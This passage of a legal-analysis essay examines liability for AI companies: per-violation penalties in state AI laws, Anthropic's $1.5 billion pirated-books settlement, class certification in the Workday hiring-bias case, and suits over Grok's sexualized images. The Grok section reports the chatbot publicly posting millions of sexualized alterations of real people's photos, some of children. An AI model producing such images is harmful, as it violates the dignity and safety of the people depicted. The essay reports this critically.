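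State laws written specifically for AI use several different units to measure liability. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which mostly forbids intentional misuse, sets one range of penalties for each violation and another for each day a violation continues. California has one law on the safety plans of developers of the most powerful models and another that lets injured users of companion chatbots sue. New York has a law on AI companions and has passed one on powerful models, the RAISE Act. Colorado passed an act in 2024 on AI systems that make important decisions about people, then postponed its start. As passed, the act treated a breach as a deceptive trade practice, which the state's consumer protection law counts separately for each consumer or transaction.

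The last column shows the arithmetic for an error that affects 10 million people and lasts a year. Most of these laws would not cover an ordinary billing mistake.

| Law | Start | Penalty or damages | Total for the year-long error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, AI governance | January 2026 | $80,000 to $200,000 per violation that cannot be cured | $200,000 at most for one violation, up to $2 trillion if each person counts |
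| Texas, continuing violations | January 2026 | $2,000 to $40,000 per day | Up to $14.6 million |
| California, powerful models | January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million for one failure |
| California, companion chatbots | January 2026 | Actual loss or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | At least $10 billion if each person counts once |
| New York, AI companions | November 2025 | Up to $15,000 per day | Up to $5.5 million |
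| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Up to $1 million for a first failure |
| Colorado, 2024 act | Postponed | Up to $20,000 per consumer or transaction | Up to $200 billion |

The penalties set per day or for a single failure avoid absurdly large totals, but they are low for a large developer. A fixed $1 million suits a missing safety report better than a harm that grows with the number of users. Regulators could find several violations in one episode, which would raise the total somewhat. Laws that count each person affected can produce absurdly large totals, and a judge applying them would have to decide how far to reduce the sum with no more guidance than Mathew had.

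### The standard example with a proportional cut

The table applies the proportions from the New Mexico privacy case to the $10 billion maximum in the standard example. The last column shows the lowest probability of the firm losing at which the $60 million fix is worth buying.

| Sum in the New Mexico case | Share of the maximum | Firm pays | Compared with the $200 million harm | Chance of losing that justifies the fix |
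|---|---|---|---|---|
| State's request, $35 billion to $40 billion | 16% to 18% | $1.6 billion to $1.8 billion | 8 to 9 times | 3% to 4% |
| Mathew's penalty, $25 billion | 11.4% | About $1.1 billion | Over 5 times | 5% |
| Meta's higher figure, $3.45 billion | 1.6% | $157 million | About four-fifths | 38% |
| Meta's lower figure, $345 million | 0.16% | $15.7 million | Less than a tenth | None is high enough |

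The firm can pay $1.1 billion, though it would lose more than half its net worth. At that amount, the expected penalty equals the harm if the firm has a little under an 18% chance of having to pay. A chance that low is plausible for a state penalty, because an attorney general has a limited staff and many companies to watch. A multiplier therefore makes more sense here than in a class action, unless the firm had reported the error itself and the state was certain to sue.

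Suppose the firm had also told all its customers, in 26 separate statements, that its bills were accurate. New Mexico's method would then yield 260 million violations, and the same 11.4% would come to nearly $30 billion, although the customers would still have lost $200 million. The firm could have avoided most of that extra liability by saying less about its billing system, even if it corrected none of the bills.

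## The Anthropic book settlement

The AI company Anthropic downloaded millions of pirated books and settled the resulting copyright case for $1.5 billion before a jury heard it. In American copyright cases, each copied work counts as one violation, and most of the argument is about the amount owed for each. A jury can set that amount, whereas in New Mexico's case against Meta the jurors counted the violations and a judge then chose the penalty. The amount can be anywhere from $750 to $150,000 per book, so nobody could say whether Anthropic might owe a few hundred million dollars or a trillion.

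### From $750 to $150,000 a book

A copyright owner who wins in court can choose between actual and statutory damages. *The Wrongs of Copyright's Statutory Damages*, an article in the Texas Law Review, describes how statutory damages work. They ordinarily range from $750 to $30,000 for each work. The maximum rises to $150,000 if the infringement was willful, and the minimum falls to $200 if the infringer had no reason to know it was breaking the law. Either side can ask for a jury to set the amount. Jurors may consider the owner's actual loss, the defendant's conduct and the need for deterrence, but they have no formula for weighing these factors, and some awards have been hundreds of times the harm.

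The infringer owes one award per work in each lawsuit, however many copies it made. Congress expected this to prevent excessive liability, according to a column in Communications of the ACM. Counting works keeps the total down when someone makes a thousand copies of one novel, but raises it when a company makes one copy each of a million novels. The music service MP3.com copied 4,700 CDs, and a judge said he would award $25,000 for each, or about $118 million. The company settled for $53.4 million. One estimate of what Google might owe for scanning library books reached $3.6 trillion, though Google later won its case.

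### Seven million downloads

The *Order on Class Certification* (2025) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California describes how Anthropic got its books. In June 2021, a co-founder copied about five million files from Library Genesis, a pirate library. In July 2022, the company took two million more from another pirate library, the Pirate Library Mirror, after checking which books it already had. Anthropic meant to keep them all "forever". In 2024, it began buying printed books and scanning them instead.

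Three authors sued Anthropic in August 2024 (*Bartz v. Anthropic*). In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled on fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Judge Pauses Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Settlement*, he held that training a language model on the books was fair use, as was scanning books the company had bought, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Alsup later explained that Anthropic could still bring evidence at trial that it had used the pirated copies only for training, so the company had not yet lost on that point.

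On July 17, 2025, Judge William Alsup certified a class of copyright owners whose books Anthropic had downloaded from the two pirate libraries. Nobody knew yet how many books the class would cover. Anthropic had assumed five million in its own damages estimate, and the maximum damages for that many books would be $750 billion. Fortune's *A copyright lawsuit over pirated books could result in business-ending damages* (2025) reported a figure of $1.05 trillion from the law professor Edward Lee, which is the maximum for seven million books. According to Law360, Anthropic cited potential damages of hundreds of billions of dollars when it asked to appeal.

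The final class list had 482,460 works, about 7% of the seven million downloaded files. The list was shorter because Alsup had limited the class to books with a standard catalog number whose owners had registered them with the US Copyright Office in time to qualify for statutory damages, and because duplicates counted once.

| Award per work | 482,460 works | 7 million works | Chance of losing that much at which $1.5 billion is a fair price |
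|---|---|---|---|
| $200, innocent infringement | $96 million | $1.4 billion | None is high enough |
| $750, ordinary minimum | $362 million | $5.25 billion | None is high enough |
| $3,109, the settlement | $1.5 billion | $22 billion | 100% |
| $30,000, ordinary maximum | $14.5 billion | $210 billion | 10% |
| $150,000, willful maximum | $72 billion | $1.05 trillion | 2% |

The last column uses the 482,460 works. A company that expected to lose and pay the minimum damages would not have agreed to $1.5 billion. If Anthropic thought it had a 50% chance of winning, settling made financial sense only if it expected damages after a loss to average at least $6,200 per book.

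### Pressure to settle

A week after Alsup certified the class, Anthropic asked him to halt the case while it sought an appeal. Anthropic (2025) told him it might have to negotiate a settlement "regardless of the strength of its case". It described itself as the smallest of the companies facing such suits and warned of "business-threatening" damages. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Seeks Appeal of Authors' Class in AI Training Dispute* (2025) reported that Anthropic, in its petition to the Ninth Circuit, complained of "inordinate pressure on Anthropic to settle notwithstanding the merits".

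A class action can pressure a company to settle for more than its expected loss. Suppose a company has a 10% chance of losing each of 482,460 claims worth $30,000. If every owner sued separately and the verdicts were independent, it would lose about 48,000 cases and pay about $1.4 billion. In a single class trial, it would have a 90% chance of paying nothing and a 10% chance of paying $14.5 billion. The average is the same, so a company indifferent to risk would settle for up to $1.4 billion either way. But a company that could not survive a $14.5 billion verdict may pay much more to avoid the single trial, and that extra payment has little to do with the merit of the claims. In practice, most owners would never sue separately, so certifying a class raises the average payment as well as the risk.

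The rules on appeals make a large verdict more dangerous. A defendant that wants to delay payment while it appeals must usually post a bond, and *Anthropic faces potentially business-ending copyright lawsuit* explains that the defendant may need collateral for the full sum. A company could therefore fail before a higher court could correct a mistaken award. The class answered that the two sides had agreed to cap the bond at $5 billion, according to Mealey's *Class Responds To Anthropic, Amici's Attempt At Immediate Appeal* (2025). That cap still exceeded Anthropic's annual revenue, which Fortune put at $4 billion.

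TechNet (2025) and four other industry groups filed a brief supporting the appeal. So did Authors Alliance (2025), an authors' organization that favors wide access to books. It objected to the financial pressure on Anthropic and argued that the case would affect how everyone could use books in training. Its members had reason to want a ruling, because another judge in the same district had just decided a similar dispute in favor of Meta.

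Claims of willfulness add to the pressure on defendants to settle. *The Wrongs of Copyright's Statutory Damages* cites an empirical study in which the great majority of copyright plaintiffs alleged willful infringement, but courts found it in a small fraction of the cases that plaintiffs won. The article suggests that many plaintiffs allege it to frighten defendants into larger settlements.

### Was the pressure unfair?

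Alsup refused to halt the case. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Stay* (2025) calls Anthropic's forecast a "doomsday calculation" that assumed it would lose on every point. If the company lost big, he wrote, it would be because what it did wrong "was also big". His reasoning is a good defense of damages that grow with the number of books, but it is weaker on the amount per book, since a jury could award $150,000 for a book that Anthropic could have bought for a tiny fraction of that.

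Anthropic also had a tactical reason to predict that the case could ruin it. Transformer's *Anthropic's piracy could make its copyright battle existential* notes that a party asking a court to halt proceedings typically has to show irreparable harm. Lee thought the company's arguments for delay were overblown, but he expected very large damages if it lost at trial.

Two days after Alsup's refusal, Anthropic asked the Ninth Circuit for an emergency halt. It signed a settlement later that August, before the court had decided whether to hear an appeal. The company could plainly afford the $1.5 billion, which equaled four or five months of revenue, and about a week later it announced that it had raised $13 billion from investors. It is less clear whether it could have survived a verdict ten times as large, and investors might not have come forward with a December trial still ahead.

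The outcome of the other claims is the best evidence that the merits still mattered. The plaintiffs also asked Alsup to certify a class for the books Anthropic had bought and scanned. He refused because he had already found that copying lawful. He also rejected a third class, for a pirated collection called Books3, because its records were too poor to identify the books reliably. Anthropic therefore paid about $3,100 for each listed book it had pirated and nothing to the owners of the scanned books. If it had settled purely out of fear, the payments would not have followed the line between lawful and unlawful conduct so closely.

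Without a class, probably few, if any, owners would have sued, too. The class lawyers valued their time on the case, including work still to come, at $27 million. An author with one book could win at most $150,000 and would have faced the same fight over fair use. The owners of 1,802 works, less than 0.4% of the list, left the class in time. About 100 authors and publishers who opted out have since sued together, but only after the class lawyers had gathered the evidence and a judge had ruled on the main legal questions.

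### Who got the money

Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case, approved the settlement on July 20, 2026. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) notes that $3,000 per work is four times $750, the ordinary minimum and the most common award in copyright cases. Owners had claimed 91.3% of the works by April. None of the fund can return to Anthropic, so the company gains nothing when an owner fails to file a claim, whereas ViSalus might have gained from unfiled claims in the robocall case.

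The court received 54 objections and comments. Many authors thought $1.5 billion was too little when the law allowed $150,000 a book. The judge answered that the authors might have won nothing at trial, and that a verdict of many billions would have drawn a due process challenge. Doubt about whether such verdicts are constitutional therefore put pressure on the authors too, and helped lower the settlement amount.

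Others objected to how the money was divided. Bishop (2026), in *Objection to Motion for Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, protested that most of it would go to publishers. Under the default terms for trade books, author and publisher each take half if their contract is still in force. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* estimates that the publisher Bloomsbury, with 14,087 titles on the list, stands to receive about $21 million. The division doesn't change what Anthropic paid, so it doesn't affect deterrence. However, publishers' records did help the administrator find authors.

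The judge overruled every objection. She also cut the lawyers' fees to $101.6 million from the $187.5 million they wanted, which leaves about $3,127 for each work claimed. Three appeals followed in August. Two came from law firms that want a share of the fees, as Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ* reports. The third came from a class member unhappy with the payments, the fees and the exclusion of unregistered books. In November, the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website nevertheless gave the week of November 23 as the expected date for the first installment, about 70% of each award.

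### Does piracy still pay?

If buying and scanning a book costs $30, seven million books would cost $210 million. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion, or about $214 for each file it had downloaded, including files whose owners received nothing from the settlement. On these figures, piracy is cheaper only if the chance of paying such a settlement is below 14%. A settlement of this size deters an established company, which can expect authors to sue.

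Liability is a much weaker deterrent for a start-up. Anthropic announced in May 2021 that it had raised $124 million, and it made its first large download of books the next month. Buying the books would have cost more than the company had. By Shavell's reasoning about judgment-proof firms, a billion-dollar liability would hardly have deterred it more than one of $124 million, unless its founders were already counting on future wealth.

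The settlement's terms make it harder to treat $3,100 as the price of a license. Anthropic must destroy the pirated files, and the class gave up only its claims over past copying. Copyright owners can still sue over anything the models produce. The Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) notes that the agreement also doesn't cap claims against other companies, and concludes that industrial piracy now carries "a hefty price tag".

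But the most visible changes in behavior came before the settlement, so it can't explain them. Anthropic switched to buying books in 2024. In November of that year, the publisher HarperCollins confirmed that it was licensing some of its nonfiction to an AI company, for a reported $5,000 a title over three years, split with the author. By then authors had been suing AI companies for more than a year, so the general threat of liability may have contributed to these changes.

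Since the settlement, both deals and lawsuits have multiplied. Universal Music settled with the AI music company Udio in October 2025 and agreed to license its recordings. The record companies had by then accused Udio of circumventing YouTube's technical protections to copy songs. The law sets damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, so a company that copies the same song three times this way may owe damages three times. Two authors sued Apple over pirated books on the day the Anthropic terms became public. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Will a jury in SF decide Anthropic's business fate* (2025), Lee had already calculated that OpenAI might face statutory damages approaching $1.5 trillion over New York Times articles alone.

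The new lawsuits are poor evidence that deterrence has failed, because they mostly concern copying from before the settlement. A fair test would require knowing where companies have obtained their books since September 2025, and few of them publish that.

### The request to lower the range

Complete Music Update's *After Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement, big tech takes aim at statutory damages* (2025) describes a submission to the US Justice Department in October 2025 from Chamber of Progress, a lobby group whose partners include Amazon, Apple and Google. The group asked the department to warn courts about the effect of huge awards on American AI and to propose reforms to Congress. It argued that legislators had designed the statutory damages system half a century ago for "discrete acts" of copying. It also complained that companies settle too early, which keeps courts from clarifying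 what fair use allows.

Both complaints have some merit. Congress did not foresee copying on this scale, and the Ninth Circuit never ruled on Anthropic's pirated library. Copyright owners can reply that a company can avoid the damages by negotiating a license first. That works with a publisher that has thousands of titles, but it is less practical for millions of books whose owners are hard to find. Anthropic told Alsup that it could not have negotiated individual deals.

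Much of the older criticism of statutory damages was about individuals. A jury ordered Jammie Thomas-Rasset to pay $1.92 million for downloading 24 songs. *The Wrongs of Copyright's Statutory Damages* argues that it is unjust to make one person of ordinary means pay such a sum to deter everyone else, even if the multiplier is correct on average. This objection has much less force for AI companies, because a corporation spreads the loss among its shareholders. The concern that damages discourage innovation applies better to them. Communications of the ACM cites a researcher who interviewed two dozen technology founders and executives and concluded that the threat of damages had discouraged new products. Founders have an interest in saying so, but they also decide what to build.

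One model for reform is Canada, where courts consider whether an award is proportionate to the actual loss. The column puts the limit at ten times that loss. If the loss is the $30 it would have cost to buy and scan each book, the limit would be $300 a work, or $145 million for the Anthropic list. Buying all the books would have cost the company $210 million, so piracy would have been cheaper even for a company certain to be caught. If the loss is a license fee of $5,000, the limit would be $50,000 a work, or $24 billion in total. The effect of a proportionality rule therefore depends largely on how a court measures the owner's loss, and Alsup's ruling that training is fair use favors the lower figure.

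### A 10% chance of losing $10 billion

In the standard example, suppose a court has certified the class and the firm thinks it has a 10% chance of losing. A firm able to pay $10 billion would settle for up to $1 billion, five times the harm. The firm in the example has only $2 billion, so if it is indifferent to risk, it would offer at most $200 million, which happens to equal the harm. Its managers might offer much more to keep the company from failing.

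| Chance of losing | Most a firm able to pay $10 billion would offer | Most a firm with $2 billion would offer |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 million | $20 million |
| 3% | $300 million | $60 million |
| 10% | $1 billion | $200 million |
| 50% | $5 billion | $1 billion |

These sums apply after a court certifies the class, but each firm has to decide whether to buy the $60 million fix long before that. If each firm thinks the chance of certification is one in four, a 10% chance of losing at trial makes the expected settlement $250 million for the richer firm and $50 million for the poorer one, so only the richer firm buys the fix.

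The fix is also worth less if it does not prevent a lawsuit. Suppose customers would sue over their bills in any case, and the court would certify the class. The firm with $2 billion then saves money by fixing the system only if the fix lowers its chance of losing by more than three percentage points. The richer firm saves money if the drop is more than 0.6 points. But if a firm would settle for the same sum whether or not it had fixed the system, neither firm has any reason to pay for the fix, even when the sum is $1 billion.

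## Class actions over automated decisions: Workday and Grok

Anthropic copied every book on its settlement list in much the same way, so a few rulings could decide the claims of nearly all the owners. Complaints about automated decisions are often harder to combine. If hiring software ranks two applicants low, one may lose a job she would otherwise have got, while the other would have lost to a better candidate anyway. Neither can easily afford to prove on her own that she would have got the job without the low ranking. A court's decision on whether to hear their claims together can therefore matter more to the company than the amount the law sets for each claim.

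### What a court has to find

People who stay in a class lose the right to sue separately over the same wrong, even if they never come to court, so federal judges certify a class only under certain conditions. The members must be too numerous to sue side by side, and they must share at least one question of law or fact. The named plaintiffs must have typical claims, and they and their lawyers must be able to represent everyone fairly. If the class seeks damages, the common questions must also "predominate" over the individual ones, and a class action must be superior to other ways of deciding the dispute, a condition that Ratner's class failed to meet.

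Predominance is the hardest of these conditions to meet in most AI cases. Suppose a bank's software charges every customer a fee that the contract doesn't allow. The court can decide once, for all customers, whether the contract allows the fee, and the bank's records show what each customer overpaid. If the bank's sales staff had instead talked customers into the fee, each in their own words, the judge would have to find out what the staff told each customer, and those individual questions would outweigh the common one.

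In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), women who had worked for the retailer wanted to sue over pay and promotions on behalf of about 1.5 million others. Local managers had made those decisions at their own discretion, and the Supreme Court found no "glue" holding the managers' reasons together, so no single answer could explain why each woman had lost out. The Court contrasted this with an employer that gives every applicant the same biased test, where one finding about the test would apply to them all.

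### Software that makes claims alike, and software that makes them differ

Daniel Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown University, argues that AI makes some claims easier to bring as class actions and others harder. When one program replaces many human decision-makers, it provides the common link between decisions that was missing in the Wal-Mart case. Lawyers can test the program for bias and question its developers about its design, and what they learn is relevant to everyone it evaluated. His examples include the suits against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords who once set them separately.

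AI has the opposite effect when it replaces something uniform. If a broker swaps a web page that all its customers read for a chatbot, each customer gets different advice, and developers deliberately add some randomness to its answers. A customer may then have to produce her own conversation to show that the broker misled her. Wilf-Townsend cautions that human advisers also say different things to different people, so a chatbot creates a new obstacle only where the old practice was more uniform and the difference matters to the claim.

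AI may also help courts with the individual questions. Suppose a negligently designed program misses cancers in thousands of patients. The lawyers could run every patient's scan through a sound program and see whose result changes, without hiring a doctor to review each file. *Artificially Intelligent Class Actions*, an article in the Texas Law Review, proposes using machine learning to answer individual questions in many kinds of class action, so that the common ones predominate. But in *Dukes* the Supreme Court rejected a plan to extrapolate from sample cases as "Trial by Formula". In 2016 it allowed a class of workers to rely on a statistical sample because each worker could have used the same sample when suing alone. Rerunning a scan should pass that test, since a patient suing alone could do the same.

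### Workday and the 1.1 billion rejections

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's recruiting software and was rejected every time. *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (BIN 1340 Dayton, 2026) reports that some of the rejections came within hours. Mobley sued Workday in February 2023. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claim that Workday intended to discriminate but let him argue disparate impact, meaning that a seemingly neutral practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage.

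In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claims to go forward as a collective action, which federal age discrimination law uses instead of a class action and which includes only people who sign up. Her order, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), identifies one policy that affected all the members, the use of Workday's AI to score, sort, rank or screen applicants. The answer to whether that system disadvantages people over 40 is the same for every member, even if employers gave its scores different weight.

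Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period at issue, so a notice might invite hundreds of millions of people to sue. Lin replied that the definition of the group would exclude many of them, and that widespread discrimination, if it had happened, was no reason to leave its victims uninformed. Alsup responded to Anthropic's "doomsday calculation" in much the same way.

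The judge's ruling was easier to win than class certification because, at that stage, Mobley needed little more than plausible allegations of a common policy and did not have to show that common questions predominated. More than 15,000 people have since signed up. If even 100 million people were eligible, only about one in 6,700 has joined. A procedure that counts only those who sign up therefore leaves out most eligible people, which is the problem class actions exist to solve.

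Several disputes in 2026 could still have ended or shrunk the case. In January Lin said that the plaintiffs' lawyers appeared to have been "asleep at the wheel" (Elletson, 2026, *Judge Questions If Workers' Attys Can Handle AI Bias Class*). A class with good claims can still fail because of its lawyers. In March she held that federal age law lets job applicants, not only employees, sue over disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts have held the opposite (HR Dive, 2026). In July she refused to let Workday appeal that ruling immediately (Law360, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*), so the 15,000 could win at trial and then lose on this point on appeal.

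On September 14, the plaintiffs asked the court to certify full classes. Workday responded on November 10, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The company argues that the classes would include millions of people who applied to hundreds of employers over six years. It says the plaintiffs are challenging three features, which two companies built and trained on different data, and that each employer decides whether to turn them on. On this account, individual managers still make the decisions, as they did in Wal-Mart, and can use or ignore the software's score.

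Workday also points out that the plaintiffs' own statements describe the same rejections and silences from 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This undercuts the inference of bias from one person's string of rejections, but it is weak evidence that the software is fair. The plaintiffs cite testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made about 27 million offers. About 12 in 13 applications therefore fail, so a moderate bias would be invisible in one person's results. A better test would compare how older and younger applicants fared at the same employer before and after it switched a feature on. Workday says the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages, although Lin suggested in 2025 that graduation years could stand in for them. She will hear both sides on March 9, 2027.

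No law in the case sets damages of $1,000 for each rejected application. Federal age discrimination law mainly compensates victims for lost wages, and doubles that amount if the employer broke the law willfully. For race and sex discrimination, federal law allows damages beyond lost pay only if the discrimination was intentional, and Lin has dismissed the intentional discrimination claim. A lost job can still be worth suing over, but these cases are expensive to prove. As Wilf-Townsend notes, a valid $100,000 claim is worth bringing if it costs $30,000 to litigate but not if it costs $200,000, and fees for experts on algorithms can easily account for the difference.

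Victims also have less government help than when the case began. The federal employment discrimination agency backed Mobley early on, but in April 2025 President Trump ordered it and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. If Lin refuses to certify the classes, separate suits will be the main federal legal risk for a company in Workday's position.

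### Grok and the altered photographs

On January 2, 2026, a woman in South Carolina posted a photograph of herself, fully clothed, on the social network X. By the next day Grok, xAI's chatbot on X, had publicly posted an altered version showing her in a revealing bikini (Hendrix, 2026). Users had been asking Grok for such pictures since late December.

There are two main estimates of how many sexualized images Grok made. The New York Times' *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) counts at least 1.8 million of women among the 4.4 million images Grok posted in nine days. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, estimated a total of about 3 million in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the Center, with help from AI, classed 12,995 images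 in a random sample of 20,000 as sexualized, then scaled the result up to all 4.6 million images.

A sample that large has a margin of error of less than one percentage point, so the main uncertainty is what counts as sexualized. The estimate for children is less precise because it rests on only about 100 images in the sample, and chance alone could move it by about a fifth in either direction. Both estimates count images rather than victims. One person may appear in many images, and some images may show people who do not exist.

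The South Carolina woman sued on January 23. She wants to represent everyone in the country whom Grok depicted in sexualized or revealing deepfakes without their consent, according to Top Class Actions (2026). In March a separate group sued on behalf of people whose childhood photographs Grok had altered. The group's law firm, Lieff Cabraser (2026), lists claims under Masha's Law, a federal trafficking law and California law.

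Masha's Law sets damages per victim, giving a person who was a victim of certain federal child abuse crimes the choice of her actual loss or $150,000. The law can cover altered photographs, since in 2012 a federal appeals court upheld $150,000 for each of two girls whose ordinary pictures a lawyer had turned into sexual ones. California's law on sexual deepfakes sets damages per "work", the unit used in copyright law, starting at $1,500. In January 2026 the US Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, a bill that would provide damages of $150,000 for victims of sexual deepfakes.

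If each of the 23,000 images showed a different child and all of them met the legal definition, damages under Masha's Law would total $3.45 billion. At $1,500 for each of 1.8 million images, damages under California's law would total $2.7 billion. Both totals are too high, because these laws require more than a revealing picture, and many of the images showed people in swimwear. CyberScoop reported that Musk said in January he knew of no "naked underage images" from Grok.

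Grok's output differed from person to person, so a court may have to ask whether each picture is explicit enough, whether the person in it consented, whether anyone else saw it, and whether the user who asked for it got around a safeguard. But the plaintiffs' central complaint is that xAI released the feature without adequate safeguards, and xAI made that decision once for everybody. They also want California law to apply to the whole class, so the judge wouldn't have to compare fifty states' laws. Open Class Actions' *Grok AI Deepfake Class Action Lawsuit*, written before the first hearings, says the common complaint makes a strong case for certification. No court had certified a class by then, and the site expected a decision on certification in late 2026 or 2027.

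Finding the class members would be harder than in the Workday case, because Workday has the applicants' names and résumés. xAI may have the pictures and the requests, but the person who made a request was often not the person in the picture. Identifying people by searching for their faces would raise the same consent problem that led to lawsuits against Clearview.

Public pressure worked faster than any of these suits could. X restricted the feature on January 14, nine days before the first suit, when governments on several continents were already asking questions. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* says that Grok's separate app reportedly continued to undress people in images. The restriction also suggests that the precaution had been available all along and was easy enough to adopt within days.

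### Flagged as a terrorist, with nobody told

A court may agree that a company wronged everyone in a class and still reject most of their claims. In 2011 a California car dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car because his credit report listed his name as a match for one on a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other criminals. The credit bureau TransUnion had compared only first and last names. It had put the same kind of alert on the files of 8,185 people, who sued as a class, and a jury awarded them more than $60 million.

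In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that only 1,853 class members could recover damages for the false alerts. TransUnion had sent those people's reports to businesses during the seven months the case examined. The other members also had false alerts in their files, but no business had seen them, and the Court compared these alerts to a defamatory letter left in a desk drawer. Federal courts can award damages only for a concrete harm, and Congress cannot create one just by making something illegal.

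TransUnion had been equally careless with all 8,185 files, yet the ruling removed the 77% of the class whose reports no business had requested in those seven months. Those requests had nothing to do with the quality of TransUnion's software. Supporters of the decision can argue that the harm was smaller than the plaintiffs claimed, and that people whose reports go out later can sue then. But this preserves deterrence only if those people do sue, and many would never learn why a dealer or landlord had turned them down.

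The ruling would affect the two AI cases differently. Grok posted its pictures of the South Carolina woman in public, so the ruling doesn't stand in her way, but a picture that a user made in the app and never showed to anyone looks more like the letter in the drawer. In the Workday case, Lin held that applicants who seek an order to change the software need only show that it made them compete on unequal terms. She thought their qualifications might matter if they seek damages. State courts can set their own rules on who may sue, so some claims that federal courts reject may end up there.

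Proving a loss is also a problem for people whose work AI companies copied. In a note for a New York University law journal, Chang argues that current rules on predominance and standing block the vast majority of class actions for actual damages in copyright suits over generative AI. The Anthropic class avoided much of this problem because copyright law lets owners claim a fixed sum per work. Fixed sums make a class easier to certify, but they also make the totals so large. Claims for actual losses produce about the right total, but courts are less likely to hear them together.

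### Contracts that forbid class actions

Many companies avoid the question of certification through terms of service that require customers to take disputes to a private arbitrator, one customer at a time. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a couple wanted to bring a class action over $30.22 in sales tax on a phone advertised as free. The Supreme Court held that federal law overrides state rules against such terms. As a result, a company that overcharges millions of customers by $30 each may face claims only from the few willing to go to arbitration over that amount.

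These clauses protect a company less well against people who aren't its customers. A person who never used X or Grok has not agreed to them, even if her face is in the pictures. Courts also require that customers have a fair chance to see the terms. Bot Mutiny reports that a federal judge refused to order arbitration in a suit over automatic renewals of SuperGrok, a paid version of the chatbot. The judge found that the notice on Grok's sign-up page was not conspicuous enough, a problem a company can fix by redesigning the page.

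Claimants' lawyers responded with mass arbitration, filing thousands of claims at once. Companies had promised to pay most of the arbitration fees so that courts would consider the clauses fair. In February 2020 Alsup, the judge who later heard the Anthropic case, ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate with 5,010 of its couriers. At $1,900 a case, the fees came to about $9.5 million before any courier had proved a loss. Amazon dropped its arbitration clause in 2021 after customers filed more than 75,000 claims.

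Other companies changed the rules instead. OpenAI's terms of December 2024, for example, group similar claims into batches of up to 50. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit refused to enforce Ticketmaster's version of such rules because it found them unfair to customers. Mass arbitration can put pressure on a company, but that pressure comes from the arbitration fees, which are the same whether its customers lost $20 each or $2,000.

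### Suing the developer, and proving less

Legislators can make class actions easier by changing what victims have to prove. Wilf-Townsend suggests placing liability "upstream", on the company that built the AI system, because the company treated everyone alike when designing it. Colorado's 2024 act did this by requiring developers to take reasonable care against discrimination, though it left enforcement to the attorney general. Courts can also hold developers liable under older laws. In June 2026 Judge Lin allowed claims against Workday under California's employment law, holding that a company that does hiring work for employers may be directly liable as their agent, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. The plaintiffs say Workday designed and ran its screening from California, so people who applied for jobs outside the state may be able to use that law too.

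One objection to holding a developer liable is that it may not know what its customers do with the system. The maker of a word processor, for example, isn't blamed for a fraudulent letter. An employer that expects the developer to pay also has less reason to check the scores it relies on. Developer liability also makes one company bear every loss. Workday's 11,500 customers could together pay far more than Workday can, so moving the whole liability to a vendor may replace many solvent defendants with one that can't pay the judgment. However, the vendor is better able to fix the system, and employers who share the liability would put some pressure on it to do so.

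Wilf-Townsend also suggests relaxing the requirement to prove that the system harmed each individual. A law can make using a forbidden system a violation even if it harmed no one. In *Baker v. CVS*, an applicant for a job at the pharmacy chain said that an AI review of his video interview amounted to a lie detector test, which Massachusetts forbids employers to require. On that theory, everyone who took the interview had the same claim, whether or not the software thought them honest. Under laws of this kind, such as the Illinois biometric law, the company has to pay everyone the system was used on, so a slight bias can result in an enormous bill. The company may then give up software that was less biased than the recruiters it replaced.

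### Harm that only a group can prove

Sometimes nobody can tell which members of a group an AI system harmed. Wilf-Townsend imagines a video site whose moderation software rejects Black creators' videos 20% more often than similar videos by others. For every 120 videos by Black creators that the software rejects, fair software would have rejected 100, so bias caused 20 of the rejections. Running the videos through a fairer program wouldn't show which 20, because two equally fair programs can produce different results for the same video.

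Each creator would have to show that bias more likely than not caused the rejection. If r is the rejection rate of Black creators' videos divided by the rate under fair software, the share of rejections due to bias is

(r − 1) / r

If r is 1.2, the share is one-sixth. On statistics alone, each creator then has a 17% chance of being a victim, so every claim fails and the company pays nothing for a moderate bias. Once r passes 2, the share exceeds one-half and every claim can succeed, including those of creators whose videos any program would have rejected, so the company pays too much for a severe bias.

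Courts faced this problem earlier in cases about toxic chemicals that raise everyone's risk of cancer. The law professor David Rosenberg proposed making the company pay for the total harm it caused and dividing the money among all the possible victims. Wilf-Townsend applies this to a broker's chatbot that steers customers into products that earn the broker more. Of the 5,000 customers who buy them, 1,000 do so because of the chatbot and 4,000 would have bought them anyway. The broker would pay for 1,000 losses, and each of the 5,000 customers would get a fifth of a full award.

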